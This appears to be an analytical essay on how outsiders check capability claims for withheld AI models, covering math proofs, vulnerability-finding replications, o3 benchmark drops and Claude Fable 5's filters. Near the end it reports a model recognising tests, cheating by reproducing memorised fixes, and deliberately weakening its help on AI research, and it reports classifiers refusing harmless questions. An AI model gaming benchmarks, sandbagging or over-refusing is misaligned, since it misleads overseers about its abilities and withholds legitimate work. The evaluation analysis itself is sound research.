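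Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. For the others, readers have to follow the argument themselves or wait for experts, who may need months for a major result. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that the company had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

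Errors turned up within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a proof with a wrong sign and the other two depended on that proof. It also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, statements and citations. OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit. Three is the minimum number of manuscripts that needed withdrawing, because nobody could have read the whole collection in a day.

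Press reports disagree about whether outside mathematicians had confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed them. International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI had consulted the group about how to publish the results, which is not the same as asking it to check the proofs.

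The size of the release also shifted the work of checking to other people. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and it objected to publishing hundreds of papers before people start checking them. Software maintainers have a similar burden. Stenberg now gets more than one security report a day for curl, four to five times the rate of 2024, and spends most of his working time on them. Few people have the skill and time to check such results, even though anyone may.

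### Help, computing and failed attempts

Even a correct proof doesn't show how the model arrived at it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. It didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose both. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

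Prompts matter because they can contain guidance. In late July, Anthropic reported weaknesses in cryptography it had found with Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) noted that the company had spent $100,000 on tokens and that its prompts had pushed the model to look for hard findings instead of easy ones. People may also help after the model has finished. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* relays OpenAI's statement that humans helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean versions of the ten August results, while the model produced the mathematical arguments.

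Most of OpenAI's October results followed one fixed procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The exceptions included two of the most striking claims, on the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture. People also edited the zeta paper for readability. OpenAI reported that its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September took the model about 88 hours, plus another 17 for formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

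OpenAI also didn't report failures alongside its August results. It claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but Willison pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In October it did disclose that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this is not quite a success rate. One family may answer several problems, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of the unformalised proofs may be wrong. OpenAI put the computing used for the average result at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service, but this is an average over results rather than over all the problems attempted. If the model spent as long on each of the 4,000 problems, it used the equivalent of about 32 hours per published family.

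Press reports don't mention OpenAI running its previous model on the same problems, so even an exact success rate for the new model couldn't show how large the gap in ability is. Outsiders can try the problems on public models, but now that the proofs are published, those models may have learned them from the web.

In February, OpenAI took part in a better-designed test called First Proof, for which outside mathematicians set ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten. Because outsiders had fixed the list, OpenAI couldn't leave out problems the model failed, though experts still had to judge the proofs. The same ten problems could also be used to compare two models, but they would reveal only a large gap. If one model solved five problems that the other failed, and the reverse never happened, the two-sided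 p-value would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 0.06. With six such problems, it would be about 0.03.

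## Replication with models that anyone can use

Once the maintainers of a program have confirmed a bug that a withheld model found, outsiders can try to find the same bug with a model they do have. In April 2026 two security companies did this with flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and one of them announced that it had reproduced Anthropic's findings. But people use the word "replication" for three different things:

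- Rerunning a test on the same model checks whether the developer reported the result correctly.
- Building an equivalent model gives outsiders something close to the withheld model, which they can then test as they like.
- Getting the same result with a different model shows that the result doesn't depend on the withheld one.

Only people with access to Mythos Preview can rerun its tests. Everyone else has to build an equivalent model or try a different one.

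### How two students rebuilt GPT-2

Outsiders have rebuilt a withheld model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It did outline how it had built the model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. OpenAI expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would and to gain time for discussion of the risks.

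That August, two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had never worked on language models before. The students adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, collected web pages linked from Reddit, and removed duplicates, very short texts and Wikipedia articles, which many tests use. Google provided the cloud computing, which they valued at about $50,000.

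To compare their model with OpenAI's, they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 18 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among 18 equally likely words. OpenAI had reported 17.48 for GPT-2 on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, where the previous record was 18.3. Gokaslan and colleagues got perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. This gave outsiders good evidence, months before they could try the original, that a model of this kind performs about as well as OpenAI had claimed.

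If the rebuilt model had done worse, nobody could have told whether OpenAI had exaggerated or the Brown students' data was poorer, because OpenAI hadn't published how it filtered the web pages. The students tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers, without success.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It published the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). By then the gap between the withheld and public versions had become small. In a survey OpenAI cited, people rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10, and that of texts from the half-sized model, which was already public, at 6.72. OpenAI gave the small difference as a reason for being more willing to release the full model.

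Anthropic hasn't published a comparable recipe for Mythos Preview, so outsiders have mostly tried to match its results with models that already exist.

### AISLE's eight models

The company AISLE uses AI to find and fix security flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave small, cheap models the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had described in most detail. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that all eight models detected the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers.

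The FreeBSD flaw is 17 years old. The code copies data from a network message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. Fort gave the models only the function containing this mistake, told them that its input came from the network, and asked them to assess its security. Each model got a single question and no tools. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

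The models' results differed much more on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Explaining it requires recognizing that certain comparisons go wrong when large numbers wrap around, as an old car's odometer does, and then working out how this affects a list the program keeps. Fort's prompt included a hint about the wraparound. One of the eight models, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120b, gave the whole explanation, and Kimi K2 gave part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code safe.

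Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security work lies in the system around the model, not the model itself. He says Anthropic overstated how exclusive Mythos Preview's abilities are, though he doesn't deny that the model is very capable.

None of the eight models came from Anthropic. The test may provide evidence about exclusivity, but it did not measure Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, or the gap between them.

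### Vidoc's runs with the predecessor

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* is more useful for the comparison because Vidoc tested Opus 4.6 alongside GPT-5.4. Vidoc ran both in opencode, an open-source coding agent, on flaws that Anthropic had described and the maintainers had already fixed.

In each case, Vidoc chose the file and the model divided it into chunks. Vidoc then ran the model as a separate agent on each chunk, with an instruction to report only concrete, well-supported vulnerabilities. Each agent could read other files to check possible flaws. For the FreeBSD flaw, the relevant agent had chunk 30 of 42, a single function of 58 lines.

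| Flaw | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, network authentication | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, network connections | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Botan, certificate checks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, video decoding | Partial in 3 runs | Partial in 3 runs |
| wolfSSL, certificate checks | Partial in 3 runs | Partial in 3 runs |

A run counted as a success if the model found the same underlying flaw, and as "partial" if it produced useful leads but did not reproduce the finding. In the best run on wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, the model found the right place in the code and detected that a check was missing, but was wrong about which check and why it mattered. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

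The OpenBSD result partly fills a gap in Anthropic's account, which gave no figure for Opus 4.6 on that flaw. Opus 4.6 recognised the flaw every time once somebody had picked the file, but the result doesn't show whether the model would have picked the file itself.

AISLE and Vidoc Security both sell security products that compete with what Anthropic offers, and both concluded that the system around the model, which is what they sell, matters more than the model. Vidoc ends its post by explaining why companies need its product. Their commercial interest is a reason to look closely at their methods. Both made that fairly easy, since Fort published AISLE's full transcripts and Vidoc published excerpts from its prompts and the number of attempts.

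The headline of The Decoder's article, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, went further than the studies by suggesting that the model itself had been debunked. The article explained that neither study disputed the model's overall performance.

### The search that isolated code leaves out

Critics objected that both companies had removed the hardest part of the job, searching for the vulnerable code. Anthropic's researchers started with whole operating systems, whereas a model that is given one function and asked about its security has very little left to search.

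Semgrep, another company that makes code-scanning software, measured how much difference it makes to show a model the whole file instead of only the faulty function. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports tests of five models on the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with eight attempts per model. When shown the whole file, Opus 4.6 never gave the right flaw as its main finding. On FreeBSD it named the right function in seven attempts, but only after correcting an earlier wrong answer.

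| Test of Opus 4.6 | What the model saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Whole file | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Semgrep | Faulty function only | 8 of 8, cause partly right | 8 of 8, cause at least partly right |
| Vidoc Security | File in chunks, one agent per chunk | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Semgrep claims in its summary that no model found the two flaws without very revealing hints, which is harsher than its own tables justify. The tables still support the objection, because the same model went from no successes to eight when it no longer had to choose where to look.

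Vidoc and Semgrep both gave Opus 4.6 the file with the OpenBSD flaw. The model succeeded in all three of Vidoc's attempts and none of Semgrep's eight. If the two set-ups had been equally good, the probability of all three successes falling in Vidoc's attempts would be 1 in 165. The scoring rules differed a little, but most of the difference in results probably comes from the harness. Vidoc's agents had to look at every part of the file, while Semgrep's single prompt let the model settle on the first suspicious thing it found.

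Fort replied to the objection that a good system narrows down where to look. A week after his first study, he tried to prove this with a deliberately simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*. The scanner sends every file to a cheap model, without choosing where to look. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own reports in several sceptical rounds. Across six models with three runs each, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the complete 1,653-line file.

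He then used OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of reports passed the model's own review. AISLE sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Some described real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one that was previously unknown. Fort says all the model calls that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD and the benchmark runs, cost under $100.

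This answers a good part of the objection, because it shows that cheap models can find real bugs in a huge program without a person pointing them to the right function. But Fort tested the famous FreeBSD flaw by scanning its file alone, which doesn't show whether the flaw would have made the top 40 in a scan of the whole kernel. He reports no such test for the subtler OpenBSD flaw. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL. The $100 doesn't cover the time people spend reading the reports.

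### False alarms

Two days after Fort published his first study, he added a test that a reader had suggested. The reader had given one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this with more models, and most of them also reported a flaw.

| Model | Flaw reported in faulty code | Flaw wrongly reported in repaired code |
|---|---|---|
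| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last three models reported a flaw whether or not it was there, so their reports were not evidence of one. This makes "eight out of eight" much less impressive, although several models explained the flaw correctly when it was present.

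In the table, the models raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs. At that rate, if a model checked a program with 10,000 functions and flagged all ten faulty ones, someone would have to find those ten among about 6,670 reports. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function still looks risky and Fort's prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false reports, ten for every real flaw.

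Fort took the result as support for his view that the surrounding system matters, since the system has to catch these errors. His scanner did better, falsely reporting the FreeBSD flaw in one of 18 runs on the repaired file. That figure doesn't cover anything else the models may have claimed about the file.

An outside rerun gives a better idea of how many false reports the scanner produces. In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, 30 reports passed the scanner's review. The researcher checked all 30 against the code and found one real defect, unrelated to the famous flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, 21 reports passed, but the famous flaw wasn't among those either, because the model had labeled it "uncertain" in two of three rounds.

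The misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of that file, and GPT-OSS-20b's review accepted it in 11 of 14 repeats. A single run would have led to the wrong conclusion about both models. The false alarms were harder to eliminate. clearbluejar reduced them from 30 to 5 by adding a stage in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw. This supports Fort, since a better system improved the results without changing the model. It also shows that his published scanner was far from producing a list a maintainer would want.

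Vidoc's post doesn't give the number of false alarms. If each of the 41 agents on the other FreeBSD chunks had a 20% chance of raising one, a reader would have faced about eight false reports along with the one real flaw.

### From a flaw to a working attack

Neither company tested Anthropic's boldest claims, which concern working exploits. Fort asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible outlines. None found the method that Mythos Preview used to get around the main technical obstacle. Several proposed alternatives, but nobody ran them. Vidoc didn't attempt an exploit.

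Fort suspects that this is where Mythos Preview really differs from other models, though he expects the gap to narrow if the others get tools and room to experiment. AISLE later claimed to have found as many flaws in FreeBSD as Mythos, but was careful not to claim that it had matched the model at building exploits.

The main evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's own Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* adds that each model had 250 attempts, five at each of 50 known flaws, so their success rates were 72.4% and 0.8%. Unlike in the replications, both models faced the same task. But no outsider has repeated the test, and it had shortcuts of its own. Every attempt began with a crash that somebody had already found, and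 Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences.

The predecessor has also reportedly exploited the FreeBSD flaw. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a polemical blog post, reports that the security group Calif used Opus 4.6 to build two working exploits in about four hours, three days after FreeBSD published its advisory. The advisory had already disclosed the flaw, so Opus 4.6 didn't need to discover it. If the account is right, Mythos Preview was not the only model that could exploit this flaw once it was known. Success on one flaw doesn't conflict with Anthropic's figure of two in 250 on Firefox, because flaws differ enormously in how hard they are to exploit.

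### A controlled test with six bugs

David and Gervais (2026), two researchers at University College London, made the most careful attempt to match the results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, they tested three models on six bugs in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the video software FFmpeg. They chose bugs for which they could find a public fix and a strong link to Mythos Preview. This excluded many of Anthropic's most dramatic claims, which outsiders couldn't yet inspect. For some of the FFmpeg bugs, they inferred the link to the model from who wrote the fix.

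The models got the right file, but not the location of the bug within it. The files ranged from 518 to 4,461 lines. Each attempt followed the same procedure:

1. A "worker" inspects the file with read-only tools and no internet access. Its prompt lists common kinds of bugs but gives no hint about this one. It may submit one finding or none.
2. A triage stage discards weak or duplicate findings.
3. A "validator", which is another run of the same model, tries to confirm or reject what is left.
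4. The researchers compare the findings with the public fix. An attempt succeeds only if the model has identified the location, the cause, the trigger and a plausible impact.

Workers and validators each had at most 15 minutes, 30 tool calls and 250,000 input tokens. Each model made three attempts per bug.

| Bug | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, network connections | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
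| FreeBSD, network authentication | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Linux, coordination between programs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, H.264 video | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, broadcast streams | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, JPEG-XS images | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Estimated cost | $60.87 | $88.08 | $3.50 |

GPT-5.5 also found the broadcast-stream bug once while working on the JPEG-XS bug in the same file. David and Gervais recorded this separately and didn't count it as a success for either task.

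The models submitted 53 candidate bugs in 54 attempts. Most were plausible and pointed to the right file but didn't match the public fix. David and Gervais think the models commit too early to the first convincing candidate. Some of these candidates may be real bugs that nobody has fixed, but David and Gervais didn't set out to check that.

Kimi K2's results varied greatly with the amount of code it was given. When Fort gave it only the faulty FreeBSD function, it reported the flaw every time. In another study, it was given the whole file and missed the flaw in all three attempts, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

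The result for Opus 4.7 is in serious doubt because the paper's methods section gives the model's identifier as `claude-opus-4-20250514`, which looks like Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. If that model ran, the single success came from a model older than Opus 4.6 and is not evidence about Opus 4.7. The difference between GPT-5.5's five successes and Claude's one could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.18).

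Three attempts are too few to show that a model can't find a bug. A model that finds a bug half the time will miss it three times in a row in one case out of eight. A model that finds it in 1% of attempts has about a 3% chance of finding it at least once in three attempts, but a more than 99.9% chance in a thousand, the number of runs Anthropic made on OpenBSD. The zeros in the table are therefore compatible with all three models finding most of these bugs in a thousand runs.

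David and Gervais conclude that their results don't refute Anthropic's claims, and that the public evidence isn't yet enough to separate the model's contribution from those of the harness and the search budget.

### What a public success says about the gap

Fort's small models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, so Mythos Preview is not the only model that can. GPT-5.5's result on the British institute's cyber range was likewise evidence that Mythos Preview's ability there was not unique. But a public model's success on one part of the work may be only weak evidence that the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is small.

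Suppose that finding a flaw takes three steps. Per attempt, an older model looks in the right place 5% of the time, recognises the flaw 90% of the time and tells it apart from its own false alarms 20% of the time. For a newer model the figures are 25%, 95% and 80%. The whole task then succeeds in

0.05 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.9%

of attempts with the older model and 19% with the newer one, a ratio of about 21. A test that hands both models the faulty function and asks whether they see the flaw would measure 90% against 95%, and the models would look nearly equal.

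The firms' reply is partly right, because a good harness can make up for much of a model's weakness. Using the same numbers, suppose a scanner makes both models look at every function. The first step then always succeeds, and the whole task succeeds in 18% of cases with the older model and 76% with the newer. This reduces the newer model's advantage from a factor of 21 to about four.

Price also matters, because Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. A buyer can make five attempts with the older model for the price of one attempt of equal length with the newer. If Opus 4.6 finds a flaw in 10% of attempts, it has a 41% chance of finding it at least once in five. A newer model that found the flaw in 35% of attempts would be far more capable per attempt but still a worse buy. This calculation leaves out the work of sorting through five times as many reports.

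One outside comparison did include a Mythos model. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tests how well models find flaws that let a website's users reach other users' data. Of 17 set-ups, Mythos came 15th in the share of known flaws it found, and an earlier Claude model found 69% more. But Mythos ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaws at once, an AI judge scored it while a program scored the others, and Semgrep had no breakdown of its costs. These conditions were too unequal to measure the gap between the models, but the result is a reason not to assume that the newest model is best at everything.

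A fairer test wouldn't need access to Mythos Preview. David and Gervais suggest a campaign like Anthropic's, in which the model ranks all of a program's files and works through them in order. They would set the stopping rule in advance, include some files without known bugs, and publish every false alarm along with the total cost. Outsiders could run Opus 4.6 this way on the old version of OpenBSD. Anthropic's thousand runs there cost under $20,000, and the same number of tokens would cost a fifth as much at Opus 4.6's prices. Opus 4.6 also came out before Anthropic described the flaw in April, so it can't have learned the answer from that description, as a newer public model might have. Vidoc succeeded in all three of its attempts and Semgrep in none of its eight, so it is hard to predict what such a campaign would find.

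## What later access shows about the first claims

If a developer releases a model it had withheld, outsiders can rerun the tests, which seems enough to settle whether the first claims were true. GPT-2 came close to this ideal because OpenAI published the full model almost nine months after describing it.

More often, the public gets a slightly different system from the one announced. The company may have kept training the model and released a later checkpoint. It may use less computing per answer than it did for the announced results, to keep the product fast and affordable. It may also put filters in front of the model that block some requests or pass them to a weaker model. The first claim may therefore have been honest even if the released system scores lower, and a high score doesn't prove that the claim was right.

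### How o3's scores fell in four months

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model it hadn't yet released, and reported its scores on two difficult tests. ARC-AGI-1 is ARC Prize's original set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned from Epoch AI.

ARC Prize ran its own test on the unreleased version, now called o3-preview, at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI ran FrontierMath itself and claimed a score of 25.2%, The Decoder reported. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) puts most rival models at around 2%.

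OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Within a week, Epoch AI and ARC Prize had both published lower scores for it.

| Test | Version of o3 | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released | Low reasoning | 41% |
| FrontierMath | Unreleased | OpenAI's own run | 25.2% |
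| FrontierMath | Released | Epoch AI's run | About 10% |

ARC Prize also tested the released model at its high setting, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, compared with the preview's 75.7%, but the tasks it answered first were also the ones it was more likely to solve. ARC Prize therefore kept the result off its leaderboard.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, able to process images as well as text, tuned for chat and other products, and given less compute for each answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but said it hadn't trained the released model directly on the benchmark. When ARC Prize published the preview's scores, it hadn't tested a version without that training, so it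 couldn't say how much the training had helped.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing or a different set of problems when it tested its model on FrontierMath. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had linked the score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time" settings, which let the model do a great deal of computing while it works on an answer.

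### Model, computing or questions?

ARC Prize used the same semi-private set of 100 tasks both times, so the choice of questions can't explain the fall on ARC-AGI-1. The effect of computing is harder to estimate. For the preview, using 172 times as much computing added about 12 points. Moving the released model from low to medium reasoning also added 12 points, though it only doubled the cost per task on the newer ARC-AGI-2. Extra computing seems to help much more at the low end.

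The score fell about 23 points from the preview's lower-compute setting to the released model's medium setting. Most of that drop might come from using less compute, or from differences in the model and its training. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which, because ARC Prize never ran the two versions with the same amount of compute.

The preview's cost was uncertain because the model wasn't on sale and had no price. *ARC-AGI-2*, a paper on the successor test, estimated $20,000 per task for the expensive setting. ARC Prize later revised its own estimate to $4,560, based on the price of another OpenAI model.

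On FrontierMath the questions did change, from 180 problems to 290, if OpenAI used the November 2024 version. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers, while 10% of 290 is about 29. If the larger set kept nearly all the old problems, the new ones may have lowered the percentage but can't explain the whole drop, because the released model solved fewer problems in total. Some of the drop must then come from the model, the computing or the harness.

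Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had given two FrontierMath scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's result in April was close to the lower one. Glazer didn't know what the higher scores in OpenAI's announcements meant, and doubted that the public could get that level of performance.

Tests of the released o3 supported the claim that it was better than its predecessor, o1. ARC Prize called o3 at its medium setting the strongest public model it had tested, and Crouse lists o3 above o1 on FrontierMath, though below OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and o3-mini. But the improvement available to the public was smaller than the December scores had suggested.

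### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

Anthropic released its first public Mythos-class model on 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview. The model came in two forms, the filtered Claude Fable 5 for everyone and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners.

Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 is Mythos Preview, the model from April. Anthropic told its partners that they would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases, for less than half the price. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also put Mythos 5's benchmark scores slightly above those of Mythos Preview. A test of Fable 5 therefore measures a close successor to Mythos Preview, and only on requests that the filters let through.

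The filters are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check each request for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, a handover known as fallback. Most testers used the API, which lets other software use the model. There, Fable 5 refused flagged requests unless the tester turned fallback on. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code recorded a switch of model only in a separate log entry, so testers who used it had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

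One restriction was harder to detect because users were not told about it. At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says that Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, and that it switched to visible refusals and handovers after researchers protested. Any test of AI research skills run in the first days may have measured the weakened version, and the logs would not show it.

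Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Difficult science and programming problems are far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary sessions, and benchmarks set off the filters more often.

| Test of Fable 5 | Share of tasks that it refused or handed over |
|---|---|
| ProgramBench, a programming test | 100% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
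| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 9% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten tests combined | About 8% |

Many of the flagged requests were harmless. An individual tester, seconds0, gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and the classifier blocked 43 of them, including every question on high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. But the security company Endor Labs saw no refusals in 200 tasks about writing secure code, so a request's subject doesn't reliably predict whether the classifier will block it.

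Several organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate the model. Some, including ARC Prize, held back private questions because of Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. ARC Prize eventually obtained scores, and its *Results* lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports an ARC Prize figure of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for "Fable-class" models, but doesn't specify which models.

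### How fallback changes a score

Suppose a new model solves 70% of the tasks in a benchmark and its predecessor solves 50%. The filter flags 40% of the tasks, and these are no harder or easier than the rest. If the predecessor answers the flagged tasks, the new model's score will be

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

The measured gap is then 12 points instead of 20. In general, if the filter flags a share f of the tasks, the measured gap is (1 − f) times the true gap. On a test like ProgramBench, where f is 100%, the fallback model answers every task, so the score contains no information about the new model.

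Testers can instead count every refusal as a failure. The new model then scores 0.6 × 70%, or 42%, eight points below the model it replaced. They can also drop the flagged tasks for both models, which restores the 20-point gap. This is the fairest way to compare abilities, but it covers only the subjects the filter lets through.

The treatment of refusals greatly affected the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Vals AI, a company that runs AI benchmarks, found that Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8 as its fallback. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered almost 38% of the test's questions after Fable 5 refused them.

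Results for a newer version, Fable 5.1, show that either number may reveal little about the model itself. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that two older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in its SRE Bench. The overall score was 22.90% (60 tasks), and it fell to 10.69% (28 tasks) when Vals AI counted all assisted tasks as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, compared with 16% of the assisted tasks. But the 67 tasks may have been easier than the others, so 42% isn't a good estimate for the whole test either.

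Agents' Last Exam reports separate results for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and those the safeguards diverted. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. The pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The published overall figure is 22.0%, but the weighted average would be 21.0% if 35% of the tasks were diverted, so the groups probably don't match the quoted refusal rate exactly.

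*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that removing the filters wouldn't settle the question, because the score would describe a version that the public can't use. That is a good objection for a customer deciding what to buy, but testers need that score to check a claim about the model's ability.

### The suspension

After the June release, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored it. The news site AInauten links the suspension to US export restrictions and says that Fable 5 came back with stricter safeguards. It also reports benchmark results about 10 points lower than in June, but it got them through another website, so they are weak evidence of how much the model's performance changed.

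While the suspension lasted, testers couldn't finish or repeat their work. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers without changing the model or its name, so two testers who ran Fable 5 a month apart could get different scores from the same weights. If someone failed to reproduce a June result, they wouldn't know whether it had been wrong or the classifiers had changed.

### What the Fable results say about Mythos Preview

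SWE-bench Verified provides the most direct outside check on one of the April scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports 95.0% for the public model, with a margin of about two points. Anthropic had reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview. Fallback mainly affected other tests in the suite, so most of the public model's score probably comes from Fable 5 itself. The result makes Anthropic's figure more believable, because an outside organisation got nearly the same score from a closely related model.

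Vals AI's run can't correct the flaws in the benchmark, however, and other testers found signs that Fable 5 gets some of its coding scores by using existing solutions. Snorkel AI (2026) ran it on 50 tasks from the coding test Senior SWE-Bench. Fable 5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8. Trials with these signs tended to also include attempts to find an existing solution. Endor Labs confirmed that Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 tasks, almost always by reproducing fixes it had memorised. If Mythos Preview behaved similarly, that would have inflated its lead over Opus 4.6.

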